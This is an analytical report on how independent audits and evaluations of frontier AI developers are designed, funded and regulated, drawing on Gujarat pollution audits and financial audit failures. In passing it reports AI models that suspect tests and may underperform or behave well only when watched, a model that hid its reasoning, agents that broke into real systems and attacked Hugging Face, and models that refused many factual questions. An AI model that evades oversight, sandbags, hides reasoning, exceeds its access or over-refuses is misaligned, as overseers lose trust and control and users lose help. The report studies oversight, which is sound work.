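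**Level 2, moderate assurance**, takes months, and the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly. The team repeats a sample of the company's own tests, interviews staff in several departments about how they make decisions in practice, reviews records of computing power and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. This can reveal sloppy work and a habit of reporting only favourable results. The auditor still assumes that the sample is representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. In January the authors expected Level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and recommended it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

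METR's work on the pace of research at Anthropic this autumn had some features of Level 2, such as internal data and staff interviews, but METR did not check the company's records against the unreleased models.

**Level 3, high assurance**, is a continuous engagement over several years. Auditors have white-box access to every model and may examine any decision, if possible while the company is making it. Detailed records of computing power let them confirm that the company has not done a large undisclosed training run. Someone other than the company must fund the audit, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports. This audit would catch most concealment, unless the company had tampered with the monitoring equipment or every auditor was dishonest or incompetent.

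At **Level 4, very high assurance**, evaluators assume that the company might be trying to cheat and has ample resources to do so. Several teams that share no tools or staff work in parallel. They make unannounced inspections, test samples of the computer hardware for tampering and offer rewards to employees who reveal hidden computing power. This level draws on arms control, and its designers suggest that it could one day verify an agreement on AI between the United States and China.

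By very uncertain estimates, a Level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a Level 2 audit $1 million or more, and either of the higher levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for companies with billions in revenue, so the shortage of people able to do the work is probably a greater obstacle than the cost.

The 737 MAX shows how much the choice of audit level matters. Like the FAA, a Level 1 auditor relying on the company's documents would have accepted Boeing's description of MCAS as an addition to an older system. A Level 2 auditor might have learned the truth by interviewing the engineers, but only if they were willing to talk and the auditor happened to ask about MCAS. Brundage and colleagues designed only the two upper levels to deal with deliberate deception.

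### Four days with Astra

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The standard also covers conflicts of interest and evaluators' control over their own methods and conclusions.

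SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, says it applies the standard by asking for models without safety filters, telling readers which versions it received, and stating in its public report if it thinks its access was inadequate. Developers see the report in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they may not remove unfavourable results. SecureBio also goes beyond the standard by keeping some test questions entirely private. If a model does much better on the questions that other people have seen, it may have learned the answers in training.

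These rules did not give SecureBio enough time to evaluate OpenAI's Astra. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days before the release, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. It then received only four business days, or six calendar days. SecureBio noted in its disclosure that under AEF-1 an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

Other evaluators face similar time pressure. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. He expects this to get worse. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators had about a week with each of two Anthropic models in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

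In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests and find obvious problems. Designing a new test for an unfamiliar ability takes longer, as does finding out why a test failed. If a model scores badly because the evaluator's software did not connect it to the right tools, the evaluator has to notice, repair the software and run the test again. An evaluator who runs out of time may report that the model lacks an ability when the real problem was the test. A low score after four days is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, while a high score is much more reliable because the model has done the task.

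Evaluators also need time at the end of the process, when developers are still changing their safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a problem with the model's safeguards that OpenAI said it had fixed before launch. According to the company, its own testing confirmed that the final version blocked every verified serious method of getting past its protections against hacking. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could not properly run the tests it needed to verify this, so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's account of the released version.

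A longer evaluation would not necessarily solve this, because a model may change so much over 20 business days that the evaluator ends up testing a different version from the one released. The developer could freeze the model, which delays the release, or give the evaluator a few more days to retest whatever has changed. The second option would cause less delay, and would probably have been enough for AISI to check the final safeguards.

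Evaluators have little power to insist on better terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He thinks only a law requiring outside evaluations, and setting how extensive they must be, would change this. AEF-1 lets readers see that an evaluator had too little time, but it cannot make a developer give the evaluator more.

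In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the scientist Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that the AEF-1 standard makes evaluators independent at all. He imagines an evaluator who worries that anything less than a glowing report will lose him both a job at the company and an invitation to the next evaluation. He argues that AEF-1 overlooks pending job offers and recent employment, and cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage. The incentive to please developers is real, but it does not show that any particular evaluator has softened a report. SecureBio, for example, reported publicly that OpenAI had given it less time than agreed, despite the risk of displeasing the company.

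### Models that suspect a test

AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to see whether it behaved as its developer intended. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and the figure does not show how often the model behaved differently as a result. It would also help to know how often the same model suspects a test during ordinary work. If it almost always does, its good behaviour in tests might carry over to real use. It would be more worrying if the model could tell tests from real use and behaved well only when it thought someone was checking.

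This kind of evaluation awareness mostly weakens reassuring results, which are the ones a developer needs to justify a release. If a model breaks into a computer network during a test, it is able to do so, whether or not it believed it was being tested, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or may be holding back. Similarly, in tests of behaviour, a model that never lies to its testers may be honest or merely cautious.

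Alarming results can also mislead. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed this summer, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the systems it broke into were real. A model that treats its situation as a simulation may do things it would otherwise avoid, so its behaviour could suggest worse intentions than it has. The harm to the systems' owners would be the same.

Evaluation awareness affects short outside tests most. Evaluators with only a few days have to use scenarios prepared in advance, which are more likely to look artificial than ones built around the developer's own tools and records. They also cannot see how the model behaves with customers or inside the company, so they have nothing to compare their results with. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, faced both limits with Claude Sonnet 4.5. As Charnock and colleagues note,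 Apollo had less than a week with the model, and it warned that evaluation awareness might explain the low rates of deception it found.

Reading the model's reasoning helps if the model writes down its suspicions. But a model can learn to leave things out, as a Google model did when a training penalty accidentally reached its reasoning. Evaluators with deeper access can also analyse the model's internal activity for signs that it is deliberately underperforming, or fine-tune it to bring out an ability it has not shown. Brundage and colleagues include a search for such hidden abilities in Level 2 but not in Level 1.

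Developers are better placed than outsiders to make tests realistic, because they have records of real use and complete access to the model. They also have more reason to accept a reassuring result. Outside evaluators who want a realistic test therefore need some of the developer's material, which is one of the main arguments for letting them work inside the company.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

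In the summer of 2025, rivals OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, and they published the results that August. Each company relaxed some of its models' usual safeguards for the tests. Brundage and colleagues list the exchange among the promising early developments in outside assessment.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for behaviour such as flattering users and helping with misuse. It reported that o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, was at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models were good at following the developer's instructions when these conflicted with a user's message. In one test of factual accuracy, Claude models refused up to 70 percent of the questions,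 while OpenAI's models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

Whether refusing is better than guessing depends on what the judge values, and each company had built its models and tests around its own answer. A company that judges a rival's model on this point is therefore partly judging a design choice. Tests written for one company's models can also put another's at a disadvantage, for example if they are designed around a particular way of using tools.

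Still, a rival has advantages few other outsiders have. Its staff have built similar models, know how they usually fail and can afford to run large tests. If both companies train their models in similar ways, the rival might miss a flaw the models share, but it would probably notice a problem specific to one company faster than a consultant would.

A rival cannot easily judge anything that depends on confidential information, because no developer would let a competitor read its training records, interview its staff or study the internal activity of an unreleased model. A rival therefore gets little more than black-box access. The 2025 exchange involved models that were already on the market, and no release depended on the outcome.

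Commercial interest could also lead a company to exaggerate a competitor's faults, or to understate them if the competitor is about to publish a report on the company's own models. Anthropic's favourable verdict on o3 is some evidence against the first worry but not the second. A regulator that used rivals as evaluators would have to choose the tests and receive the results directly, so that the two companies could not trade lenient reports.

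### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators can in principle overcome many of the limits on outside testing because they work inside the developer. Anthropic's September arrangement with Accenture was the first of its kind, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he is interested in a similar one.

An open letter appeared on 18 September, within days of the Accenture announcement. Its more than 100 signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and a member of METR's staff, all of them signing in a personal capacity. They called on every leading AI company to embed evaluators, and the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out the terms they wanted:

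- Evaluators should control what they publish, and should have no other significant commercial business with the company.
- Each company should take in several evaluation organisations, and allow them to make their disagreements public.
- Companies may remove material only to protect interests such as trade secrets, privacy, security and public safety, and must do so within a limited time.
- Companies must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, including through lawsuits.
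- Evaluators should have the access that senior staff doing comparable risk assessments have, including private conversations with employees.

Accenture's arrangement appears not to meet the first condition, because the firm also promotes Anthropic's tools to other businesses. However, the letter calls only for excluding "significant" business, so whether the arrangement meets the condition depends on how much that work is worth to Accenture.

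Anthropic's October agreement with METR comes closer to what the letter asked for. Six people will have employee-level access, METR can publish without Anthropic's prior approval, and Anthropic has only a limited right to redact. These terms are much stronger than those of METR's earlier work, which let Anthropic veto one review and remove key evidence from another. They matter most when METR and Anthropic disagree, because readers could then see more of the evidence and judge it themselves.

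Employee-level access also gives evaluators more time. Those already working on site do not have to wait for 10 days' notice of a launch to begin testing. They can follow a model from training to internal use, base their tests on real tasks and see when staff change a safeguard shortly before release. They could also use records of how the model behaves in ordinary work to check whether it behaves better in tests.

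Under the FAA's Organization Designation Authorization, members of Boeing's unit were company employees who also had a duty to the FAA. METR's embedded evaluators will instead be outsiders with inside access to Anthropic, and that access rests only on an agreement with the company. Anthropic does not control their careers, but they have no public authority, and no regulator has the right to read their findings.

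The two arrangements are likely to fail in different ways. Some of Boeing's unit members noticed the flaws in MCAS, but their concerns never reached the FAA. An embedded evaluator could publish a similar flaw, but would have to learn of it without an employee's years of work on the system, so private conversations with staff may be more useful to the evaluator than access to every file. The letter's signatories asked for such conversations, but the letter does not cover retaliation against employees who take part in them. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October has given employees elsewhere a reason to be careful.

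One objection is that six people cannot cover Anthropic, which trains several models at a time, changes its safeguards often and produces far more records than anyone could read. The evaluators would have to choose what to examine, and would often depend on employees to tell them where the problems were. The FAA's Boeing office was also badly outnumbered, but the unit members it oversaw were at least supposed to judge compliance on its behalf.

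Six people could review more of the records by using AI to search them. Using Claude would mean relying on the system they were there to judge, while using a competitor's model would require Anthropic to expose its most sensitive material to a rival's product. METR could avoid both problems by downloading an open-weight model and running it on a secure computer, although that model would probably be less capable than the ones under examination.

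METR's team can still do useful work without covering everything. It could thoroughly test a few claims on which Anthropic's argument depends, such as the claim that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. A regulator could treat the result as confirmation of those claims, but not as evidence that nothing was wrong elsewhere in the company. The letter's signatories asked for several evaluation organisations at each developer partly because no single group has all the necessary skills. But the same few organisations would then have to staff teams at every leading laboratory, and few people are qualified to join them.

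## Choosing, paying and accrediting private assessors

METR will have unusual freedom inside Anthropic, but Anthropic chose METR and could presumably decline to renew the arrangement. In most industries that rely on private assessors, the company under assessment chooses and pays its assessor. This rewards leniency, because a company that dislikes a report can hire another assessor the next year, and its competitors soon learn which assessors are lenient. Standards can fall without bribery, as strict assessors lose clients to lenient ones.

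AI evaluators feel similar pressure even when they take no fee. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's new auditing laws, on what evaluators tell her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that evaluators were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

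### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to remove this pressure comes from factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with a high potential to pollute must submit an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the plant's smoke and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment in Gujarat with the regulator's help, which they report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

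Gujarat already had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified every audit team and recertified it every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. But plants chose and paid their own auditors, and the regulator did little to check the work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

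The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers left 240 of them under the old rules and, for a randomly chosen 233, made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
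- Engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning. Half of these back-checks took place within 10 days of the original visit.
- In the second year, the fund paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

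Under the old rules, 29 percent of the readings were false passes, in which the auditor reported a pollutant as within the legal limit when it was not. The pattern was clearest for airborne particles, where auditors reported 93 percent of plants as within the limit but back-checks found 59 percent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks. The auditors seem to have chosen numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

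The changes cut false passes by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Some false passes remained, since auditors still reported suspiciously many particle readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and they reported higher pollution at the plants that could not choose or pay them. The terms of the job therefore explain much of the dishonesty, and hiring more honest auditors would probably not have been enough.

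About six months after the last audit visit, a separate survey found that average pollution at the plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They also had the most to fear, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for serious violations. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten.

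The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes depended on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, back-checks alone would have been weak, because a reputation for leniency would still have won business. Random assignment would have achieved little if the fee had been too low to pay for any measurements. This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

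### What may not carry over to AI

Gujarat's regulator had a legal limit for each pollutant and a standard way to measure it, so a large gap between an audit and its back-check was good evidence of a bad audit. But two competent AI evaluators can get different results from the same model because one is better at drawing out its abilities. Paying evaluators to match a back-check could do harm by penalizing an evaluator who found a danger that everyone else had missed.

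The market is also much smaller. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms worked on the 473 plants. There are perhaps half a dozen leading AI developers, and only a handful of organisations could assess one thoroughly. If a regulator assigned evaluators at random, it would soon send the same evaluator back to the same developer.

AI evaluators would probably also go wrong in a less obvious way. Nobody has shown that any of them invents results. An evaluator who wants to be invited back is more likely to accept a short deadline, put off an awkward question or describe a bad result gently, and a back-check of the numbers would catch none of this. A central fund would end the evaluator's dependence on the developer's money. But a pollution auditor needs only a few hours at the chimney, while an AI evaluator needs the developer's continuing cooperation, so the developer would keep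 most of its influence unless the law guaranteed access.

More honest audits made the plants cleaner because the regulator could punish them for what the auditors found. No authority in the United States can yet stop the release of an AI model because it did badly in an audit.

These differences would make the Gujarat reforms harder to copy, but they give no reason to trust the arrangement that failed there. Certification, workload caps and compulsory rotation did not keep auditors honest when plants could choose them and nobody repeated their measurements to check them.

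### Lessons from Enron and Wirecard

Financial auditors have a job closer to an AI evaluator's, because they judge a company's account of itself and have no instrument that can settle the matter. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts from investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from the audit in 2000 and slightly more from other work for Enron. The Andersen partners who dealt with Enron depended on that client far more than the firm did, which may explain why the firm's need to protect its worldwide reputation did not make them stricter. Andersen lost that reputation and most of its business within a year.

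In response, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the other services that auditors may sell to companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects those firms' work and can fine them. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In 2013 the researchers knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

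Credit rating agencies rate bonds and usually take their fees from the sellers. One study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by bond sellers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by sellers seemed to have more business at stake.

The German payments company Wirecard failed in June 2020, after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee, without directly asking the bank that supposedly held much of the money to confirm the balance. The official body that oversaw auditors in Germany did not prevent this. Such a body usually reviews an auditor's files after the event, and only someone who checked whether the documents in those files were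 true would have seen Wirecard's problem.

EY could ask a bank for confirmation, but an AI evaluator seldom has an equivalent outside source. A company that rents out data centres could confirm how much computing power a developer used, which would help to expose a secret training run, but nobody outside the developer can confirm how a model behaved in an internal test. AI evaluators therefore have even more reason than financial auditors to gather evidence themselves.

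### Who pays the evaluators inside AI companies

Accenture will assess Anthropic while earning money from it in another line of business, as Andersen did with Enron. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the evaluation work over five years. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it says that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources".

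Anthropic's position has some merit, since no such pool exists and the company says the work is urgent. But a firm that has invested $1 billion in a service with one main customer will find it hard to lose that customer. The arrangement would look better if Accenture sold the same service to several developers and so depended less on each one.

METR has avoided this problem by refusing payment from AI companies and their executives, and it plans to use its own funds for its work inside Anthropic. It still depends on developers for computing power, which can cost more than staff time. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face this summer, it used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). It used them to have GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read more than 70,000 messages that about 1,200 agents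 had exchanged.

A version of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, and METR's Ryan Greenblatt called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI to do the reading. OpenAI was the subject of the inquiry, the supplier of its main tool and the source of much of its budget. METR disclosed that it relied on free computing power, but disclosure did not end that reliance. A fund that paid only evaluators' salaries would solve just part of the problem, because they would still have to ask developers for credits.

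Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. These ties are a fair subject for scrutiny, because AI safety is a small field in which evaluators and developers often know each other, and such ties can influence a judgement without any payment. In November, however, METR criticised how Anthropic had described the speed of its research, which is some evidence that the ties have not made METR lenient. Sacks's objection would apply to almost any evaluator with enough expertise, including many whom a government might hire.

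The signatories of the 18 September open letter, who numbered more than 200 by early October, also wanted to exclude evaluators that had other significant business with the company they were evaluating, were "owned or governed by frontier AI companies", or accepted payment that depended on their findings.

The letter does not object to developers paying evaluators, so Anthropic's fees to Accenture are acceptable provided they do not depend on the results. But even with a flat fee, an evaluator's future income can depend on its results if the developer decides each year whether to renew the contract. The letter's main protection against this is to have several evaluators at each company, all free to disagree in public. An evaluator that softened its report would risk embarrassment if another published a harsher one. This protection fails if the developer picks all the evaluators, or if they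 all want to be invited back.

### Licensed assessors that compete

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who studies regulation and AI, wants governments to create *regulatory markets*, in which a government sets safety outcomes, licenses private regulators and holds them accountable for achieving those outcomes. AI developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, has proposed a similar scheme that he compares to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned it into model legislation. Most current bills call the private regulators *independent verification organisations*, or IVOs.

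Supporters of the scheme argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies do, and that rules written today will soon be out of date. They expect private assessors, who are closer to the technology and compete for business, to develop better tests and update them faster. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* adds that the scheme separates the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standard. Under Fathom's version, developers choose whether to take part, and those that do gain "legal clarity" and a certificate that customers can trust.

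*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law & AI, objects that developers would typically select and pay the independent verification organisations (IVOs) that certify them. Competition leads assessors to improve whatever the developers paying them value. A developer might want the most rigorous IVO if courts and customers gave its certificate more weight, or it might want the fastest and cheapest. In Gujarat, competition among certified auditors drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing one properly.

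Hadfield would answer that a government could take away a lenient private regulator's licence. Gujarat's regulator could likewise withdraw auditors' certificates, but it did not know which auditors deserved to lose them until somebody repeated their readings. A government could not judge IVOs by their results on catastrophic risks, because lenient and strict ones would have identical records until the first catastrophe. It would have to repeat some of the IVOs' work, which would require some of the same experts that the scheme was meant to save it from hiring.

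The more a certificate protects a developer in court, the more a lenient certifier can charge for it. The first version of SB 813, a California bill, would have protected certified developers from all claims for harm caused by improper use of their models. *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, a 2025 commentary on that version in The Dispatch, compares the certifiers to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The law that California eventually passed is more cautious, and makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

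### Insurance as an alternative

The Institute for Law & AI prefers requiring AI developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to look for problems and to charge careless developers more. Insurers played a similar role in early aviation, when their association had aircraft inspected before the federal government took over.

Insurers may also invest in safety that no single company would pay for. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI compares this to fire safety. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses around it, but its owner does not benefit from protecting them and so spends too little. An insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood saves money on every house. Similarly, an insurer covering several AI developers might pay for better tests of whether models can be hijacked, which all of them could use.

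This works well for harms that are common enough to price. The attacks that AI agents carried out on outside companies this year are an example, because they did measurable damage and will probably happen again. It works less well for catastrophes. Suppose a developer has a policy that pays up to $1 billion and its model causes $100 billion of damage. The insurer loses no more than it would in a $1 billion disaster, so it has little reason to spend money on preventing the larger one, and the developer would probably be bankrupt either way.

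Insurers may not want to cover AI anyway. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes insurers writing AI exclusions into their policies and a lack of the data on past losses needed to set prices. CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents to supply that data. For catastrophic losses that would strike many policyholders at once, it wants Congress to prepare a government backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. A backstop might persuade insurers to offer cover, but it would also relieve them of the losses they would otherwise try hardest to prevent. CSIS also recommends licensing IVOs, so it evidently does not see insurance as a replacement for them.

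Insurance could still be a useful addition, because an insurer that had to pay for ordinary incidents would want to read the audit reports and would complain if they were useless.

### Pooled money and an auditor of auditors

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists thinks companies and governments should pay evaluators from a common pool. She told Jefferson Public Radio that direct payment risks repeating the mistakes of the bond-rating business.

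The Gujarat experiment combined a central fund with random assignment. A fund would do much less if each developer could still choose its evaluator. Assigning evaluators without a central fund is more promising. If a public body assigned the evaluator and fixed the fee in advance, it would matter less whether the developer paid the evaluator directly, because the developer could neither withhold the money nor switch to another evaluator.

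The pool would also need a secure income. Developers that contributed voluntarily could stop after an unfavorable report, and a government could cut the budget when money is short. The PCAOB's funding is a better model, since it comes from a compulsory fee that listed companies and brokers cannot reduce in response to a strict inspection. A similar fee on AI developers would be small compared with a large developer's revenue, even if it paid for the most thorough audits.

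Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, to judge the assessors. The government would approve its standards, and the body could revoke an assessor's accreditation. They also propose graded certificates with endorsements for particular specialties, so that an organisation qualified to test for biological risks would not automatically be qualified to review a company's security. They want standard terms of engagement to stop developers shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move in either direction between companies and auditors. Several co-authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and would come under such a body. This gives them an interest in how it is designed, though it is perhaps reassuring that the body could revoke their employers' accreditation.

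A body that oversaw AI auditors by reviewing their files, as overseers of financial auditors mostly do, could find sloppy work but would probably miss a fraud like Wirecard's. Gujarat's back-checkers went to the plant and took the reading again, which was more expensive. In an AI audit, a second team could similarly retest a sample of the first team's claims on the same version of the model. The developer would have to keep that version available and give a second organisation access to it, and only a body with legal powers could insist on either.

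Of these designs, assignment by a public body, a fee that the developer cannot influence and unannounced repeat tests have the best evidence, though it comes from another industry. Competition among licensed IVOs has the least. Its advocates have good reasons to want private expertise, but they need to address who chooses the assessor.

### What American law asks for

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit, with the first audits due from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A yearly audit suits a company's procedures better than its models, because a developer may release several models between audits. Requiring independent audits will not in itself prevent the problem in Gujarat, where the law also required annual audits by outsiders.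 Preventing it depends on who selects the auditors and whether anybody repeats their work.

California has begun by regulating the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes as the first in the nation to govern who may conduct AI audits. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law will have to be on a public register from January 2029. Registered auditors must:

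- refuse a job if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity;
- not evaluate their own earlier work;
- not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months;
- describe the limitations of the audit in their report, and keep their records for at least 10 years.

The state can remove an auditor that breaks these rules and refer the case to the attorney general. If Accenture's evaluations counted as audits under the law, the rule on business interests would raise a serious question about Accenture's other work for Anthropic. The 12-month rule covers people who move from a company to its auditor, but not auditors who hope for a job at the company. Brundage and colleagues' waiting periods would address that second group.

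SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of independent verification organizations (IVOs), which must show expertise in AI risk to win the state's approval. They will report every year on their methods and on any funding sources that could affect their independence. Neither law requires developers to be audited, so a frontier developer can ignore both. Even a developer that volunteers might learn little about whether its models are safe, since an audit of compliance with SB 53 would mostly check whether the company follows its own safety framework.

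Newsom asked four experts, including Hadfield, to advise on stronger rules, and the state published their recommendations in November. According to the summary in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and release. Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026), give regulators their findings unredacted. Under that rule, the state could have read the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report in November.

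The recommendations also call for the state to consider assigning auditors to developers, as the researchers did in Gujarat. CalMatters reports that a surcharge on the fees companies pay their auditors would fund a public computing service, which suggests that companies would still pay auditors directly. Direct payment would be acceptable if the state also fixed the fees. Otherwise, a developer could reward a friendly auditor with a generous contract, and the surcharge would give the developer a small extra reason to order less auditing.

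None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to act on the incident reporting and shutdown powers in the same package. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin thinks the state is better placed than Congress to move quickly because its governor and legislature broadly agree, but he expects a court challenge.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July with support from both parties, would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut's pilot programme allows a state department to approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Under both schemes, developers would typically choose and pay the IVO.

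The White House accord of 29 September works the same way but without a licence. Its six signatories promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and NPR found that no common standards govern how evaluators work with AI companies or what their reports must include. Each company can therefore decide whom to count as independent. These choices may have a lasting effect, because the companies must hire their auditors by the end of this month, a year before the Illinois audits begin. By the time those audits start, the auditors they hire will have more experience of the work than almost anyone else.

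A legal duty can also make audits worse. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to persuade a company to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan warns, by contrast, that companies left to volunteer will stage tests to reassure the public without really looking for problems. The evidence from Gujarat partly supports both views. Audits there were compulsory, and plants bought the cheapest paperwork that would pass. The audits improved when the researchers changed the terms on which auditors worked, while the legal duty stayed the same.

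### Internal control and notified bodies in the EU

The EU's AI Act gives accredited private assessors, called *notified bodies*, a role in approving *high-risk* systems, but not general-purpose models. High-risk systems are products or uses that the Act lists because they can seriously affect people's safety or rights. A national authority designates notified bodies, monitors them and can withdraw the designation.

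For most of the listed uses, including hiring, education and credit scoring, developers assess their own systems, a procedure the Act calls internal control. The developer checks its quality system and technical documents against the requirements, signs a declaration and puts the EU's CE mark on the system, with no outside review required beforehand.

A stricter rule applies to biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. The developer may use internal control only if it has fully applied technical standards that the EU recognises. If those standards do not exist, or the developer has applied only part of them, a notified body must examine the developer's quality system and documents. AI that is part of a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device, goes through that product's usual assessment, which for riskier devices involves a notified body.

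It is sensible to accept a developer's self-assessment only where a detailed standard exists, because the developer then has less to interpret and an inspector can more easily catch a false declaration later. By that logic, frontier models would need an outside assessor, since they have hardly any settled standards. But the Act leaves them to the European Commission, which can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts appointed in June. TNW notes that the panel can issue an alert about a dangerous model, which allows the Commission to start investigating.

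Notified bodies must be independent of the developer and its competitors, and they may not sell the developer consulting services, so none could be in Accenture's position. But the developer can normally choose any notified body designated for its type of system, and it pays the fees. The Act makes an exception for biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, which a public authority assesses instead. EU legislators evidently saw that letting developers choose their assessors could be a problem, at least for systems built for the state.

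Notified bodies have had little chance to show how strict they will be. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until, at the latest, December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products. It said the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessors the system needs.

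## Government testers

Developers do not pay government testers and cannot replace them with more lenient ones, the way the plants in Gujarat could replace their auditors. The testers' staff can hold security clearances, which let them compare a model's abilities with what spies and criminals can already do. But in the United States and the United Kingdom, government testers see an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to share it, and they cannot stop its release, whatever the tests find.

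### Who tests for the public

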